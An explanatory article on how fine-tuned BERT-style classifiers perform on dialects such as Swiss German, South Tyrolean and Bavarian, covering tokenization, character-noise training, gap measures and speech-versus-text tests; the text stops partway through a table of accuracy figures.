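# How well fine-tuned text classifiers handle dialects: Swiss German, Spanish varieties, Romanian and Moldovan news

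## Text classifiers, dialects and how a gap between them is measured

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. It can sort news articles by topic, mark tweets as positive or negative, flag hate speech, or recognise that someone talking to a phone wants to set an alarm. Since about 2018, the usual way to make one has been to take a language model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and train it a little further on labelled examples. Those examples are nearly always in a standard variety, the codified written form of a language, such as Standard German. People also write in Swiss German, in Peruvian Spanish or in the Romanian of Chișinău newspapers. "Variety" here means any form of a language tied to a region, country or group. The term avoids the dispute over what counts as a dialect and what as a language, which is why *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia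 and colleagues, 2024) uses it for everything it tests.

How well a classifier performs on a variety missing from its training examples depends on the task, on how the variety differs from the standard and, to a considerable degree, on how one measures performance.

### How a classifier is built

The classifiers are built on an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the method that most later work follows. In the first step, pre-training, the developers pick 15% of the word pieces (words or parts of words) in running text at random, hide most of them, and train the network to restore them from the words on both sides. The text needs no labels, so developers can use a lot of it. The original English BERT was trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The smaller of its two sizes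 has 110 million parameters and turns each word piece into a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the whole sentence around it.

The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the vector at that marker represents the whole text. The developer adds one new layer, a table of weights with a row for each label and a column for each of the vector's 768 numbers. Multiplying the vector by the table gives one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A classifier for 18 kinds of voice command therefore needs 13,824 new weights. Training then adjusts all the parameters, old and new. Fine-tuning is fast enough that any result in the BERT paper can be replicated within an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

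A classifier's encoder may have processed little or none of a dialect in pre-training, and its labelled examples may contain none of it. Zero-shot dialect transfer means training a classifier on the standard variety only and testing it on a dialect. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, reserve "zero-shot" for cases where the tested variety was absent from every stage of training, though they acknowledge that the web text used to pre-train an Italian encoder may well have contained some Neapolitan.

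Some encoders are monolingual, pre-trained only on German or only on Spanish, for example, while others are multilingual. The best-known multilingual encoder is mBERT, a version of BERT. According to Hugging Face's description of one release, *BERT multilingual base model (uncased)*, it was trained on the 102 largest Wikipedias, which include German, Spanish, Romanian and even Bavarian, but not Swiss German. XLM-R, which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, was instead trained on more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages. These also include Standard German but not Swiss German, as Vamvas, Aepli and Sennrich (2024) note in *Modular Adaptation of Multilingual Encoders to Written Swiss German Dialect*.

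When Conneau and colleagues increased the number of training languages from 7 to 100 without enlarging the network, average accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 71.8% to 67.7%, because each language had a smaller share of the parameters. Enlarging the network recovered part of the loss. It is therefore unclear whether a German-only encoder or one trained on a hundred languages is the better starting point for any given dialect.

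Encoders cannot write text and get less attention than chatbots, but they remain in wide use for classification, particularly where speed matters, and developers still build new ones. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) extended coverage to more than 1,800 languages, while *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) started from a base of 35 languages and produced versions for Spanish and Catalan. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues, 2025) compared mBERT with two generative models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2, after fine-tuning all three on the same dialect tasks. At telling Swiss German dialects apart, mBERT scored 0.59 (on a scale up to 1), against 0.49 and 0.46 for the generative models, and it also did better on topics and question answering. Both generative models were small, though, and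 were trained in a compressed form to save memory, so the result is only weak evidence about the largest generative models.

### One letter, two different pieces

Before an encoder like BERT processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into subword tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The list has 30,000 entries for the English BERT and 250,000 for XLM-R. The tokenizer usually keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into several tokens. The network learns a starting vector for each token in pre-training. The list comes from the pre-training text, so it fits that text's spelling.

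Srivastava and Chiang show how a small spelling difference in a dialect can change a tokenizer's output. "Will it be sunny today?" is "Wird es heute sonnig?" in Standard German and "Isches hüt sunnig?" in Swiss German. "Sonnig" and "sunnig" differ by one letter, and a German speaker unfamiliar with Swiss German would still guess the word at once. But the German BERT tokenizer splits "sonnig" into "sonn" and "ig" and "sunnig" into "sun" and "nig", so the two words share no pieces. The second split also loses the adjective ending "-ig", which is common in German and much like English "-y", while "nig" is not an ending.

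The network's layers combine each piece with the pieces around it, so a familiar context can make up for an odd fragment. But a question this short has hardly any context, and "sunny" is probably the only word that points to the weather label.

Researchers often estimate how much dialect spelling will hurt a model by counting the pieces its tokenizer splits words into. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) explains that a model may have to recompose an unusual spelling from several pieces, and can perform worse than it would on a word that is a single piece. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) cites earlier work by Blaschke and colleagues in which a high share of split words strongly predicted poor transfer from one language to another. But the count is only a rough guide. Kanjirangat and colleagues divided the number of tokens in a sentence by the number in its English translation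 (for German, mBERT's tokenizer gives 1.26) and compared this ratio with test scores. The ratio tracked performance closely when models picked an answer out of a passage, but only moderately when they classified topics. In dialect identification, the two better models did better on more fragmented text, presumably because unusual fragments are a good clue to where a writer comes from. The count also can't distinguish the dialect spelling "sunnig" from standard German "sonnig", since both have two pieces.

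### Spelling, vocabulary, grammar

Dialect differences go beyond pairs like *sonnig* and *sunnig*. *Saar-Voice* (2026), a collection of recordings in the dialect of Saarbrücken, divides the differences from Standard German into three levels, which also work well for other languages.

Spelling differences mostly reflect a different pronunciation and leave the word recognisable, and many are regular. Honnet, Popescu-Belis and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Translation of Low-Resource Spoken Dialects*, wrote rules that turn Swiss German "Angscht" into "Angst" (fear), "Gmeinde" into "Gemeinde" (municipality) and "Regierig" into "Regierung" (government). Such rules easily produce errors. Changing a final "-ig" to "-ung", for example, would turn "sunnig" into "sunnung", which is not a word in any variety of German. The procedure keeps a conversion only if the result is on a list of known words.

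Tolerance for misspelling doesn't help when a dialect uses a different word altogether. In Saarbrücken a potato is a "Grumbier" and a pavement a "Troddwaa", from French "trottoir", where Standard German has "Kartoffel" and "Gehsteig". In a subtler example from Srivastava and Chiang, the German voice commands mostly use "Alarm" for an alarm clock and the Swiss German ones "Wecker". Both words are in the German encoder's vocabulary, so the tokenizer handles them without difficulty, but during fine-tuning only "Alarm" often appeared with the alarm labels. Other words exist in both varieties with different meanings. *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024) mentions "lässig", which means "cool, nice" in Swiss German and "casual" in Standard German, a difference that could mislead a sentiment classifier.

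Dialects also differ in grammar. Swiss German has one past tense, the perfect, where Standard German has two, and the Saarbrücken dialect has its own articles and adjective endings. Grammatical differences probably matter least for classifying whole sentences, because the topic of an article or the purpose of a command seldom depends on tense. But different endings also change how the tokenizer splits a word.

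Swiss German shows all three levels together, and it has no fixed spelling. Dolev and colleagues describe what linguists call medial diglossia, in which people in German-speaking Switzerland speak Swiss German in almost every setting and write Standard German. Children learn to write Standard German from primary school on, but nobody teaches them to spell their dialect, so when they do write it, mainly in text messages and on social media, they improvise, partly by ear and partly from German habits. Honnet and colleagues list "chlyni", "chliini", "chline", "chli" and "chlii" as ways of writing the word for "small" (Standard German "kleine"). Spellings vary between regions, within one dialect and even within one person's writing. The dialects also differ from one another in sound and vocabulary, which multiplies the written forms of each word, according to *STT4SG-350* (2023), a corpus of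 Swiss German speech.

The national varieties of Spanish and Romanian are in a very different position. The Spanish-speaking countries share a spelling code, the *Ortografía de la lengua española* of 2010, which their language academies wrote together. ASALE, the academies' association, calls spelling the area in which the unity of the language shows most clearly. Moreno de Alba, presenting the work, said that almost all its rules allow a single answer, with a recommendation for the few cases where usage differs. The remaining disagreements can be very small. *La Ortografía de la lengua española (2010) y su impacto* (Renau, Nazar and Díaz, 2022) examined how far newspapers in five countries had accepted the new rules, and one of its test cases was whether "guion" (script, hyphen) has an accent.

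Romania and the Republic of Moldova likewise share a written standard. Soviet Moldova wrote the language in Cyrillic until 1989, and Transnistria still does, but newspapers in Chișinău and Bucharest now use the same alphabet and almost the same spelling. The spoken Moldavian dialect differs from this standard, but people speak it on both sides of the border. So a Spanish tweet differs from a Peruvian one, or a Romanian article from a Moldovan one, mostly in word choice and topic.

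### When more than the language changes

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later has to handle. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally. A body of text has a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y, and a shift occurs whenever this distribution differs between training and test. P(X, Y) is the product of P(X), the distribution of texts, and P(Y | X), the distribution of labels for a given text.

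A change of dialect changes the distribution of the input text, P(X), but so do most other differences between two collections. Tweets from Lima and Madrid differ in their Spanish, but also in the politicians and football clubs they mention. A classifier trained on newspapers and tested on chat messages faces a change of genre along with any change of dialect. If different people annotate the two collections, they may also disagree about whether the same ironic remark is negative, which changes P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the text. A low score on Peruvian tweets could come from dialect, topic, genre or labelling.

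Translation is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of language. If someone translates the same commands from German into Swiss German, the content, genre and labels stay the same. However, the test then also reflects the translator's own dialect and spelling. In a Swiss corpus that Dolev and colleagues use, speakers of different dialects translated the word "derzeit" (currently) in the same German sentence as "zur Ziit", "momentan" and "derziit". Another approach is to vary language and genre separately. Honnet and colleagues did this for machine translation from Swiss German, and found that having training and test text from the same region mattered more than having them from the same genre. Their result is for translation with very little training data, so it may not carry over to classifiers.

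### Drop, shortfall and relative gap

Suppose a classifier trained on Standard German scores 90 on a Standard German test and 70 on a dialect test, a drop of 20 points. A second classifier, trained on dialect examples, scores 75 on the same dialect test, 5 points higher than the first.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | score on the training variety minus score on the other variety | 90 − 70 = 20 points |
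| Shortfall | score of the classifier trained on the tested variety minus score of the one trained elsewhere | 75 − 70 = 5 points |
| Relative gap | drop divided by the score on the standard variety | 20 / 90 = 22% |

Users notice the drop, but it compares scores on two different tests, one of which may be harder. The shortfall compares two classifiers on the same test, so the test's difficulty cancels out. Calderon and colleagues, who call the two measures source drop and target drop, show that they differ by exactly the gap between the two home scores, here 90 − 75 = 15 points. In their study of more than 14,000 shifts between kinds of text, a large drop often came from a move to harder material. The shortfall can even be negative, when a classifier trained elsewhere beats the one trained on the same kind of text as the test. Faisal and colleagues use the relative gap to compare dozens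 of varieties. The same difference in points produces a larger relative gap when the score on the standard is low.

For dialects, the shortfall can understate how much the dialect lowers the score, because the other 15 points may not be due only to a harder test. Both classifiers in the example start from the same encoder. If that encoder was pre-trained on no dialect text, fine-tuning on dialect examples fixes only part of the problem, and the score of 75 is low because of the dialect. The second classifier may also have had fewer examples to learn from, since labelled dialect text is scarce. A small shortfall means that labelled dialect examples, in the quantity available, would help little, but a better encoder might still help.

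### How much of a gap is chance

Test sets for dialects are small, so their scores are uncertain. If a classifier has a true accuracy of p (the share of all such texts it would get right) and the test has n independent examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 300 sentences and an accuracy of 75%, that is √(0.75 × 0.25/300), or 0.025. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 5 points, so the true accuracy could well be 71% or 79%. The margin shrinks to 2.7 points with 1,000 examples and 1.1 points with 6,000.

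In the invented example, with 300 sentences in each test, the 20-point drop has a margin of error of about 6 points and is clearly real. The 5-point shortfall has a margin of about 7 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. That margin is too wide when both classifiers are tested on the same sentences, because then only the sentences that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. Five points are 15 sentences out of 300. If the dialect-trained classifier alone is right on 20 sentences and the other alone is right on 5, the margin is about 3 points, and the shortfall exceeds it. If the counts are 45 and 30, the margin is between 5 and 6 points, and the shortfall could still be due to chance. Few papers publish these counts.

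Training is a second source of chance. The new output layer starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different classifiers. Srivastava and Chiang fine-tune every model five times and report the average with a 95% interval. That interval reflects variation between training runs but not the chance involved in which 300 sentences were chosen, since all five runs used the same ones.

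## Commands to a voice assistant in Swiss German and South Tyrolean

To act on a command, a voice assistant has to identify what the person wants, called the intent, and the details, called slots. In "Add reminder to swim at 11am tomorrow", the intent is to add a reminder, and the slots are "swim" and "11am tomorrow". Finding the intent is ordinary text classification, with one label for the whole command, while finding the slots means labelling every word.

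### Where the test commands come from

Classifiers for dialect commands are usually tested on xSID, a dataset that van der Goot, Sharaf and colleagues (2021) introduced in *From Masked Language Modeling to Translation*. They drew 400 commands at random from an English collection by Snips and 400 from one by Facebook. Native speakers, most of them co-authors, translated the commands into 12 other languages, and every translation kept the intent label of its English original. One of these languages is South Tyrolean, an Austro-Bavarian dialect with no standard spelling that about 450,000 people speak in an Alpine province of northern Italy. The random draw produced some duplicates, and after talking to a team that works on a real assistant, van der Goot and colleagues kept them so that common requests would count for more.

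Swiss German commands came later, for a 2023 competition on this task run by the organisers of VarDial, a workshop series on dialects and closely related languages. *Findings of the VarDial Evaluation Campaign 2023* (Aepli, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition. Native speakers translated the commands from English into the Swiss German of Bern and into Neapolitan. They did not see the German or Italian versions, so they had no Standard German wording to copy.

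The training commands in xSID are of lower quality than the test commands. The dataset has 43,605 training commands in English, and its German training set is a machine translation of them. Aepli and colleagues report a BLEU score of 25.93 for the German translation and 44.73 for the Italian one. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human translator's wording, on a scale up to 100. A classifier "trained on Standard German" has therefore learned from fairly rough German.

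The number of intents also differs between sources. Van der Goot and colleagues give 16, while Srivastava and Chiang give 18, as does a later competition paper, *HiTZ at VarDial 2025 NorSID* (2024). Snips has seven intents and Facebook twelve, which makes 18 if a weather intent that occurs in both is counted once. Perhaps only 16 of these occur among the translated commands.

### The drop without any repair

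Srivastava and Chiang fine-tuned German BERT on 10,000 German commands in each of five runs and tested each classifier on 300 commands per variety. The classifiers averaged 98.2% on German. The published averages for the dialects are 74.9% on Swiss German and 59.5% on South Tyrolean, but later results suggest that these two figures were probably swapped.

The score drops by 23 points for one dialect and 39 for the other. The test commands are translations of one another, so the drop mostly reflects the difference in language. Nobody can calculate how far the classifier falls short of one trained on dialect, because xSID has no dialect training set.

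The five classifiers score about the same on German, where the 95% interval is 0.6 points either way, but on the dialects the intervals are 7.4 and 8.8 points. Classifiers that a developer could not tell apart on a German test can therefore differ a lot on dialect because of the random start alone, so a single run is a poor guide to dialect performance.

### Misspelling the training data on purpose

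Srivastava and Chiang tried to improve performance on dialects by adding random spelling errors, called character noise, to the training text. They adapted the method from Aepli and Sennrich, whose version, published a year earlier, also includes further pre-training on noisy and dialectal text. Srivastava and Chiang left out this extra pre-training so that no stage of training would use dialect text.

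The procedure goes through the training text word by word, counting any unbroken run of letters as a word and skipping numbers and punctuation. It changes each word with a probability called the noise level, at one randomly chosen position. The paper illustrates the four possible changes with "straw". Inserting a random letter can give "sjtraw", deleting one gives "staw", replacing one gives "strow", and swapping two neighbours gives "strwa". New letters come from the alphabet of the training language, so a German word can gain an umlaut. All four changes also occur in real language variation. For example, British "colour" has one more letter than American "color", and some English speakers say "aks" for "ask".

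The classifier still needs to learn correct German, so the training set always contains a clean copy of the data. The paper's joint composition adds one noisy copy with the four kinds of error in equal shares, so at a noise level of 50%, each kind affects 12.5% of the words in that copy. The stacked composition adds four noisy copies, one for each kind of error. To keep the amount of training equal, the joint classifiers go through their data five times and the stacked ones twice, so both make ten passes over each command.

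The training set always includes a clean copy, so the share of altered words in the whole set is lower than the noise level. The table gives this share for six settings, with German BERT's published scores.

| Setting | Altered words in the whole training set | Swiss German | South Tyrolean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 74.9 | 59.5 |
| Joint, 25% | 12.5% | 71.2 | 67.3 |
| Stacked, 25% | 20% | 91.4 | 86.3 |
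| Joint, 50% | 25% | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| Joint, 100% | 50% | 94.6 | 90.4 |
| Stacked, 100% | 80% | 95.3 | 90.5 |

Most of the gain comes when between 12.5% and 20% of words are altered, and more noise adds only a few points. South Tyrolean reaches its highest score, 91.7, with stacked copies at 50%. The noise also makes the classifiers more alike, with the intervals shrinking to 1.7 and 2.9 points at the last setting in the table. Accuracy on German rises slightly, to 99.0.

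The same thing happened in Italian. An Italian encoder fine-tuned on Italian commands scored 97.5 on Italian and 79.9 on Neapolitan. Adding noise raised the Neapolitan score to as much as 93.4.

More surprisingly, noise also helped German BERT with languages other than German. Dutch went from 37.0 to 77.0, Danish from 38.8 to 65.5 and Italian from 21.3 to 44.5. The noise probably pushed the classifier to use cues that survive a change of spelling, such as parts of words that the languages share, since misspelled German can't have taught the model Italian.

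English was the exception, with 78.0 before and 77.5 after. Srivastava and Chiang suspect that the cause is the many loanwords in English. The German training commands are machine translations from English, and the encoder ignores capital letters, so it treats German "Alarm" and English "alarm" as the same word. A simpler explanation may therefore be that many English keywords were already in the training set, which left less room for noise to help.

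### The VarDial competition and a probable mix-up

Srivastava and Chiang entered their noise-trained classifiers in the VarDial competition and came first in all three dialects, with 94.2% on South Tyrolean, 89.0% on Neapolitan and 88.6% on Swiss German. The only other team's paper, *Zero-Shot Slot and Intent Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2023), lists a corpus of about 600,000 tokens from Facebook users in South Tyrol among its extra data. That team's best classifiers started from a multilingual model and were trained on all 12 of xSID's training languages. They scored 89.4%, 85.4% and 81.6% on the dialects in the same order, 3.6 to 7 points behind the winners.

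The organisers' baseline scored much lower, with 61.6 on South Tyrolean, 59.0 on Neapolitan and 47.2 on Swiss German. It was trained only on English commands, so it is a weak comparison for judging the effect of the noise. An mBERT that Srivastava and Chiang trained on German commands without noise scored 91.5 on South Tyrolean and 70.7 on Swiss German. Much of the improvement over the baseline therefore probably comes from training in a closely related language.

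The competition scores also don't match the paper's own. In the paper, the noise-trained German classifier does better on Swiss German than on South Tyrolean (95.3 against 90.5). In the competition it does clearly worse on Swiss German, and Aepli and colleagues remark that every system had its lowest score there. The two tests used different sentences. The competition had 500 test commands and the paper 300, which is the size of xSID's validation set, the part set aside for decisions during development. Chance in the choice of sentences can explain differences of about 4 points between scores like these, but the classifier's two Swiss German scores differ by 6.7.

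*Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages* (2024) also reports scores for a German BERT trained without noise on xSID's machine-translated German and tested on both dialects. The scores are close to those of Srivastava and Chiang, but the two dialects rank in the opposite order.

| Classifier | Swiss German | South Tyrolean |
|---|---|---|
| German BERT, no noise, Srivastava and Chiang | 74.9 | 59.5 |
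| German BERT, no noise, *Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages* | 57.6 | 76.2 |
| German BERT, noise, Srivastava and Chiang | 95.3 | 90.5 |
| German BERT, noise, VarDial competition | 88.6 | 94.2 |
| mBERT, German commands, no noise, Srivastava and Chiang | 70.7 | 91.5 |
| mBERT, English commands, VarDial baseline | 47.2 | 61.6 |

The Swiss German and South Tyrolean columns were most likely swapped in the paper's table for German BERT, though this is an inference from the scores. If they were, 59.5 and 74.9 agree with the later 57.6 and 76.2, and the noise-trained scores of 90.5 and 95.3 agree with the competition's 88.6 and 94.2 to within chance. It is also possible that the smaller set of Swiss German sentences happens to be easy and the larger one hard, with the reverse in South Tyrolean. But on the same 300 sentences, mBERT scored much lower in Swiss German.

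Even if the two columns were mixed up, the main result would hold, since noise lifts both dialects above 90%. The Neapolitan score is also lower in the competition than the paper's best, 89.0 against 93.4, and a mix-up can't explain that. Perhaps the 500 sentences were a little harder, or the team submitted a classifier trained with another noise setting.

Why Swiss German is harder is less clear. Aepli and colleagues suggest that it may be due to the particular dialect or the translator's habits. One of their examples, "Remind me to go to the dentist next Monday", makes this plausible. The German is "Erinnere mich am nächsten Montag zum Zahnarzt zu gehen", and the South Tyrolean version, "Erinner mi in negschtn Muntig zin Zohnorzt zu gian", follows it word for word with changed vowels. The Bernese translator wrote "Du mi dra erinnere nöchscht Mänti zum Proffumech zga", which uses "Proffumech"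 for the dentist and apparently opens with an imperative of "do" ("do remind me"), spelled like the German word for "you". A different translator from Bern might have stayed closer to Standard German, which would have raised the score.

### Is it better to start from German or from a hundred languages?

Srivastava and Chiang repeated the German experiment with mBERT, and the suspected mix-up matters most for this comparison. mBERT scored 97.6 on German, nearly the same as German BERT. In the published figures, it scored far higher than German BERT on South Tyrolean (91.5 against 59.5) and slightly lower on Swiss German (70.7 against 74.9). They conclude that a monolingual encoder may be the better choice for a variety related to its language but absent from its pre-training.

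mBERT's pre-training data offer a neat explanation of this pattern. They include Bavarian, the group to which South Tyrolean belongs, but not Swiss German. According to Hugging Face, the developers also sampled small Wikipedias more heavily than their size would warrant, so the Bavarian one had more influence than one would expect. The other languages fit as well. mBERT, trained on German commands, scored 90.9 on Dutch and 82.0 on Danish, both of which were in its pre-training, and German BERT scored below 40 on each. Swiss German, which is much closer to German than Danish is, was mBERT's worst result of all.

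If the German BERT columns are the wrong way round, however, its scores are 59.5 on Swiss German and 74.9 on South Tyrolean, and mBERT scores higher on both, by 11 and 17 points. The conclusion that monolingual encoders do better then no longer holds for classifiers trained without noise. The case that Bavarian text helped mBERT is also weaker. mBERT did 21 points better on South Tyrolean than on Swiss German, but German BERT, which was not trained on Bavarian Wikipedia, would also have done 15 points better. The Bavarian text would account for only about 5 points, less than the differences between German BERT's five runs. It may well have helped, but these experiments are weak evidence that it did.

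Adding noise to the training data changes the ranking. It raised mBERT to as much as 87.3 on Swiss German and 96.4 on South Tyrolean. mBERT gained 17 points on Swiss German, while German BERT gained 20 as published, or 32 if the columns are switched. With noise, German BERT leads on Swiss German by 4 to 8 points at the best settings, while mBERT leads on South Tyrolean by 1 to 5. So the German encoder with noisy training data seems the better choice for a German dialect that no encoder has learned from, whether or not the columns are switched.

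The noise also lowered mBERT's accuracy on Italian commands, from 73.3 to 62.5 at the heaviest setting, and its accuracy on English fell too. A multilingual encoder can recognise Italian words because it learned from Italian text, and heavy training on garbled German may damage some of that knowledge.

### Why noise can't turn "Alarm" into "Wecker"

Random errors rarely produce the dialect spelling. "Sonnig" (sunny) has six letters and the German alphabet, with umlauts and ß, has thirty, so when the procedure replaces a letter in "sonnig", it produces the Swiss German "sunnig" about once in 180 times. The classifier must instead benefit because it learns the weather label from "sonnig" and many misspellings of it, each cut into different pieces, and so depends less on any one sequence of pieces.

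The pixel study supports the idea that splitting words into subword pieces causes much of the problem. Besides German BERT, it tested a model that reads text as an image and has no subword tokens. Trained on the same German commands without noise, this model scored 83.8 on Swiss German, against 57.6 for the uncased German BERT and 62.4 for the cased version. On South Tyrolean it scored 88.6, against 76.2 for the uncased BERT and 79.8 for the cased one. On German it was slightly worse, at 97.0. The models differ in more than their input, so the missing tokenizer may not explain all of the 21 to 26 point gap on Swiss German.

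No level of noise would help where the Swiss German commands use a different word from the German ones, such as "Wecker" instead of "Alarm". Turning one into the other takes six letter changes, and the procedure allows one per word.

Standard German speakers also normally call an alarm clock a "Wecker". The word "Alarm" probably entered the training data when a machine translated the English "alarm". The difference may therefore be between natural and translated German rather than between dialect and standard, and a better translation of the training commands might remove it. It can't do much harm, because the noise-trained classifiers get more than 90% of Swiss German commands right. The encoder learned "Wecker" in pre-training, and a command to set one usually contains other clues, such as a time of day.

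Srivastava and Chiang proposed two measures to predict when noise will work. The first, lexical overlap, is the share of distinct test tokens that also occur in the fine-tuning data, |S ∩ T| / |T|, where S and T are the sets of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning and test data. The second is the average length, in letters, of the test tokens that do not occur in the fine-tuning data. Short unseen tokens are mostly fragments of odd spellings, which noise resembles, while long ones are more likely to be whole words with their own meaning, like "Wecker".

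| Fine-tuning language | Test language | Lexical overlap | Average length of unseen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | German | 92.5% | 5.3 |
| German | South Tyrolean | 89.1% | 4.8 |
| German | Swiss German | 84.7% | 4.4 |
| German | Italian | 84.1% | 4.3 |
| German | Dutch | 83.7% | 4.2 |
| German | Danish | 83.7% | 4.2 |
| German | English | 79.4% | 4.3 |
| Italian | Italian | 93.2% | 5.7 |
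| Italian | Neapolitan | 90.2% | 5.2 |
| Italian | German | 87.7% | 4.4 |

The unseen tokens in all the foreign varieties were shorter than those in the home language, which fits the claim that they are largely spelling fragments. In the same paper's tests on Romanian and Moldovan news and on Spanish tweets, the unseen tokens were mostly longer, around six letters, and noise did not improve results.

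However, the overlap predicts accuracy poorly. Swiss German and Italian have almost the same overlap with the German commands, but without noise German BERT does far better on Swiss German in every column. Of the languages other than German, English has the lowest overlap and the highest score. This is probably because the measure counts each distinct token once, however often it occurs. Languages that share an alphabet share most short fragments, so 84% of the tokens in Italian commands also appear in German ones. The few words that indicate the intent, such as those for "weather" or "remind", hardly affect the figure.

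The tasks also differ, and Srivastava and Chiang attribute much of the contrast to this. A command often names its intent, so a single recognised word can determine the label, and the 98% on German suggests that the task is easy. News topics and opinions are harder to identify from one word. The paper covers only a few combinations of task and language, so, as Srivastava and Chiang acknowledge, it can't separate the effect of the task from those of overlap and token length. They also did not analyse the errors systematically, so their explanation of why noise works rests on examples such as "sunnig".

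### Dialect grammar does little harm to intents

*Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (Artemova, Blaschke and Plank, 2024) tests changes in grammar, whereas character noise imitates changes in spelling. Its 18 rules turn a German sentence into a colloquial or dialectal one while keeping the vocabulary and most of the spelling standard. For example, they put an article before names ("der Franz Kafka"), place the family name first, replace "größer als" (bigger than) with "größer wie", or build a command with the verb "tun" (do). The "tun" rule came partly from the Swiss German half of xSID, where such commands are common.

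Applying several rules at once turns "Spiele das Lied von Eddie Vinson" (play the song by Eddie Vinson) into "Tue das Lied vom Vinson Eddie spielen". The classifier labeled this sentence as a search for a creative work instead of a request to play music. Such errors were rare.

Artemova and colleagues trained six multilingual encoders on English commands from four data sets, including xSID, and tested them on German commands before and after the changes. Applying one rule at a time lowered intent accuracy by 0.33 points on average, and applying all 18 together lowered it by 4.62 points, from an average of 76.37. Slot detection dropped much more. Its F1 score, which credits a slot only if both its boundaries and its type are right, fell by 21.6 points from 69.36.

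Finding slots depends more on grammar than recognizing intents does. "Song" and "play" point to the same intent wherever they stand in the sentence, but word order can affect where a model marks the beginning and end of a slot. Models that recognize "Angela Merkel" as one person, for example, often split "Merkel Angela" into two. Training on German commands instead of English ones, which was possible for three of the four data sets, reduced the slot loss to 6.27 points but left the intent loss almost unchanged.

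On xSID alone, all the rules together lowered intent accuracy by 5.6 points for mBERT and by 3.1 for mDeBERTa, the most robust encoder. In Srivastava and Chiang's experiment, mBERT lost 27 points on real Swiss German. The two mBERTs were trained on different commands, so the losses can't simply be subtracted, but the gap is large enough to suggest that spelling and vocabulary cause most of the loss in intent accuracy on Swiss German. On South Tyrolean, mBERT lost only 6 points in total, too few to divide among causes.

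The 4.62 points probably overstate the effect of grammar in any single dialect, because the rules come from different regions and no speaker uses all 18. The quality of the artificial sentences also depends on the rules. Two native speakers rated 200 of these sentences for naturalness, averaging 3.92 and 4.63 out of 5. They agreed less about constructions that exist only in some areas. For "will kommen" instead of "kommen will" (wants to come), one gave an average of 1 and the other of 5. mBERT and its smaller version were the only encoders in the study with German dialect text in their pre-training, and they lost slightly more intent accuracy on xSID than the others. Pre-training on Bavarian apparently didn't make mBERT better at colloquial grammar.

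Later work makes the same distinction in other languages. *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?* (2025), on commands in Norwegian dialects, lists spelling variation and syntax as separate obstacles, with syntax mainly affecting slots. It compares several remedies, including character noise.

All these commands are written, in spellings the translator made up. But people usually speak to an assistant, and the transcription software may write a dialect word in the standard way or get it wrong. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, have since added recordings of the German and Bavarian commands to xSID.

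## Swiss German and Bavarian in writing and in speech

Spoken commands have no spelling for a tokenizer to break up. Blaschke and colleagues used their recordings of xSID to test whether classifiers handle dialect better as speech than as text, and ran a smaller experiment on news topics in Swiss German. Every classifier learned its task from Standard German only.

### Text, speech, and speech turned into text

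In the text-only setup, which is the usual one, an encoder fine-tuned on written German labels written dialect. In the speech-only setup, the encoder turns sound into vectors. Blaschke and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings of German commands and tested it on recordings of dialect. In the cascaded setup, the conventional design for a voice assistant, speech recognition software transcribes the recording and a text classifier labels the transcript. The text classifiers are the same as in the text-only setup, so any difference in scores between these two setups comes from the transcripts.

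The researchers chose four multilingual encoders for text: mBERT, mDeBERTa and two sizes of XLM-R. All four had German in their pre-training data, only mBERT had Bavarian, and none had Swiss German. Each score is the average of three training runs.

The intent classifiers learned from 2,468 German commands in MASSIVE, a collection of assistant commands in 51 languages. One test uses 361 other MASSIVE commands, in German and in a Bavarian translation. The other uses 412 commands from xSID, in German and in the dialect of Upper Bavaria. The woman who translated the xSID commands into Bavarian read both versions aloud into the same microphone, so the recordings differ in language but not in speaker or sound quality. The Bavarian MASSIVE commands exist only in writing.

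The news topics come from a Swiss German corpus that Dogan-Schönberger, Mäder and Hofmann (2021) presented in *SwissDial*. They took random sentences from news articles in Standard German. For each of eight dialects, they hired one person, not a professional speaker, to translate the sentences and read the translations aloud. The translators could skip any sentence that would have sounded artificial in dialect. Each sentence is labelled with the topic of its article, even if nothing in the sentence points to that topic, which probably explains why classifiers do badly on this task even in German. Blaschke and colleagues kept ten topics, such as sports, medicine and Swiss politics. They trained on about 1,500 German sentences and tested on 396 others that exist in German and in all eight dialects.

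### Which task suffers more depends on the measure

The table shows text-only accuracy, averaged over the four encoders. The baseline is the accuracy from always predicting the most common label in the training data. The last row shows how much of the classifiers' lead over this baseline remains when the text is in dialect.

| | Intents, MASSIVE | Intents, xSID | Topics, SwissDial |
|---|---|---|---|
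| Dialect tested | Bavarian | Bavarian | Swiss German |
| Accuracy on Standard German | 93.1 | 81.8 | 54.0 |
| Accuracy on dialect | 59.7 | 58.8 | 43.7 |
| Drop in points | 33.4 | 23.0 | 10.3 |
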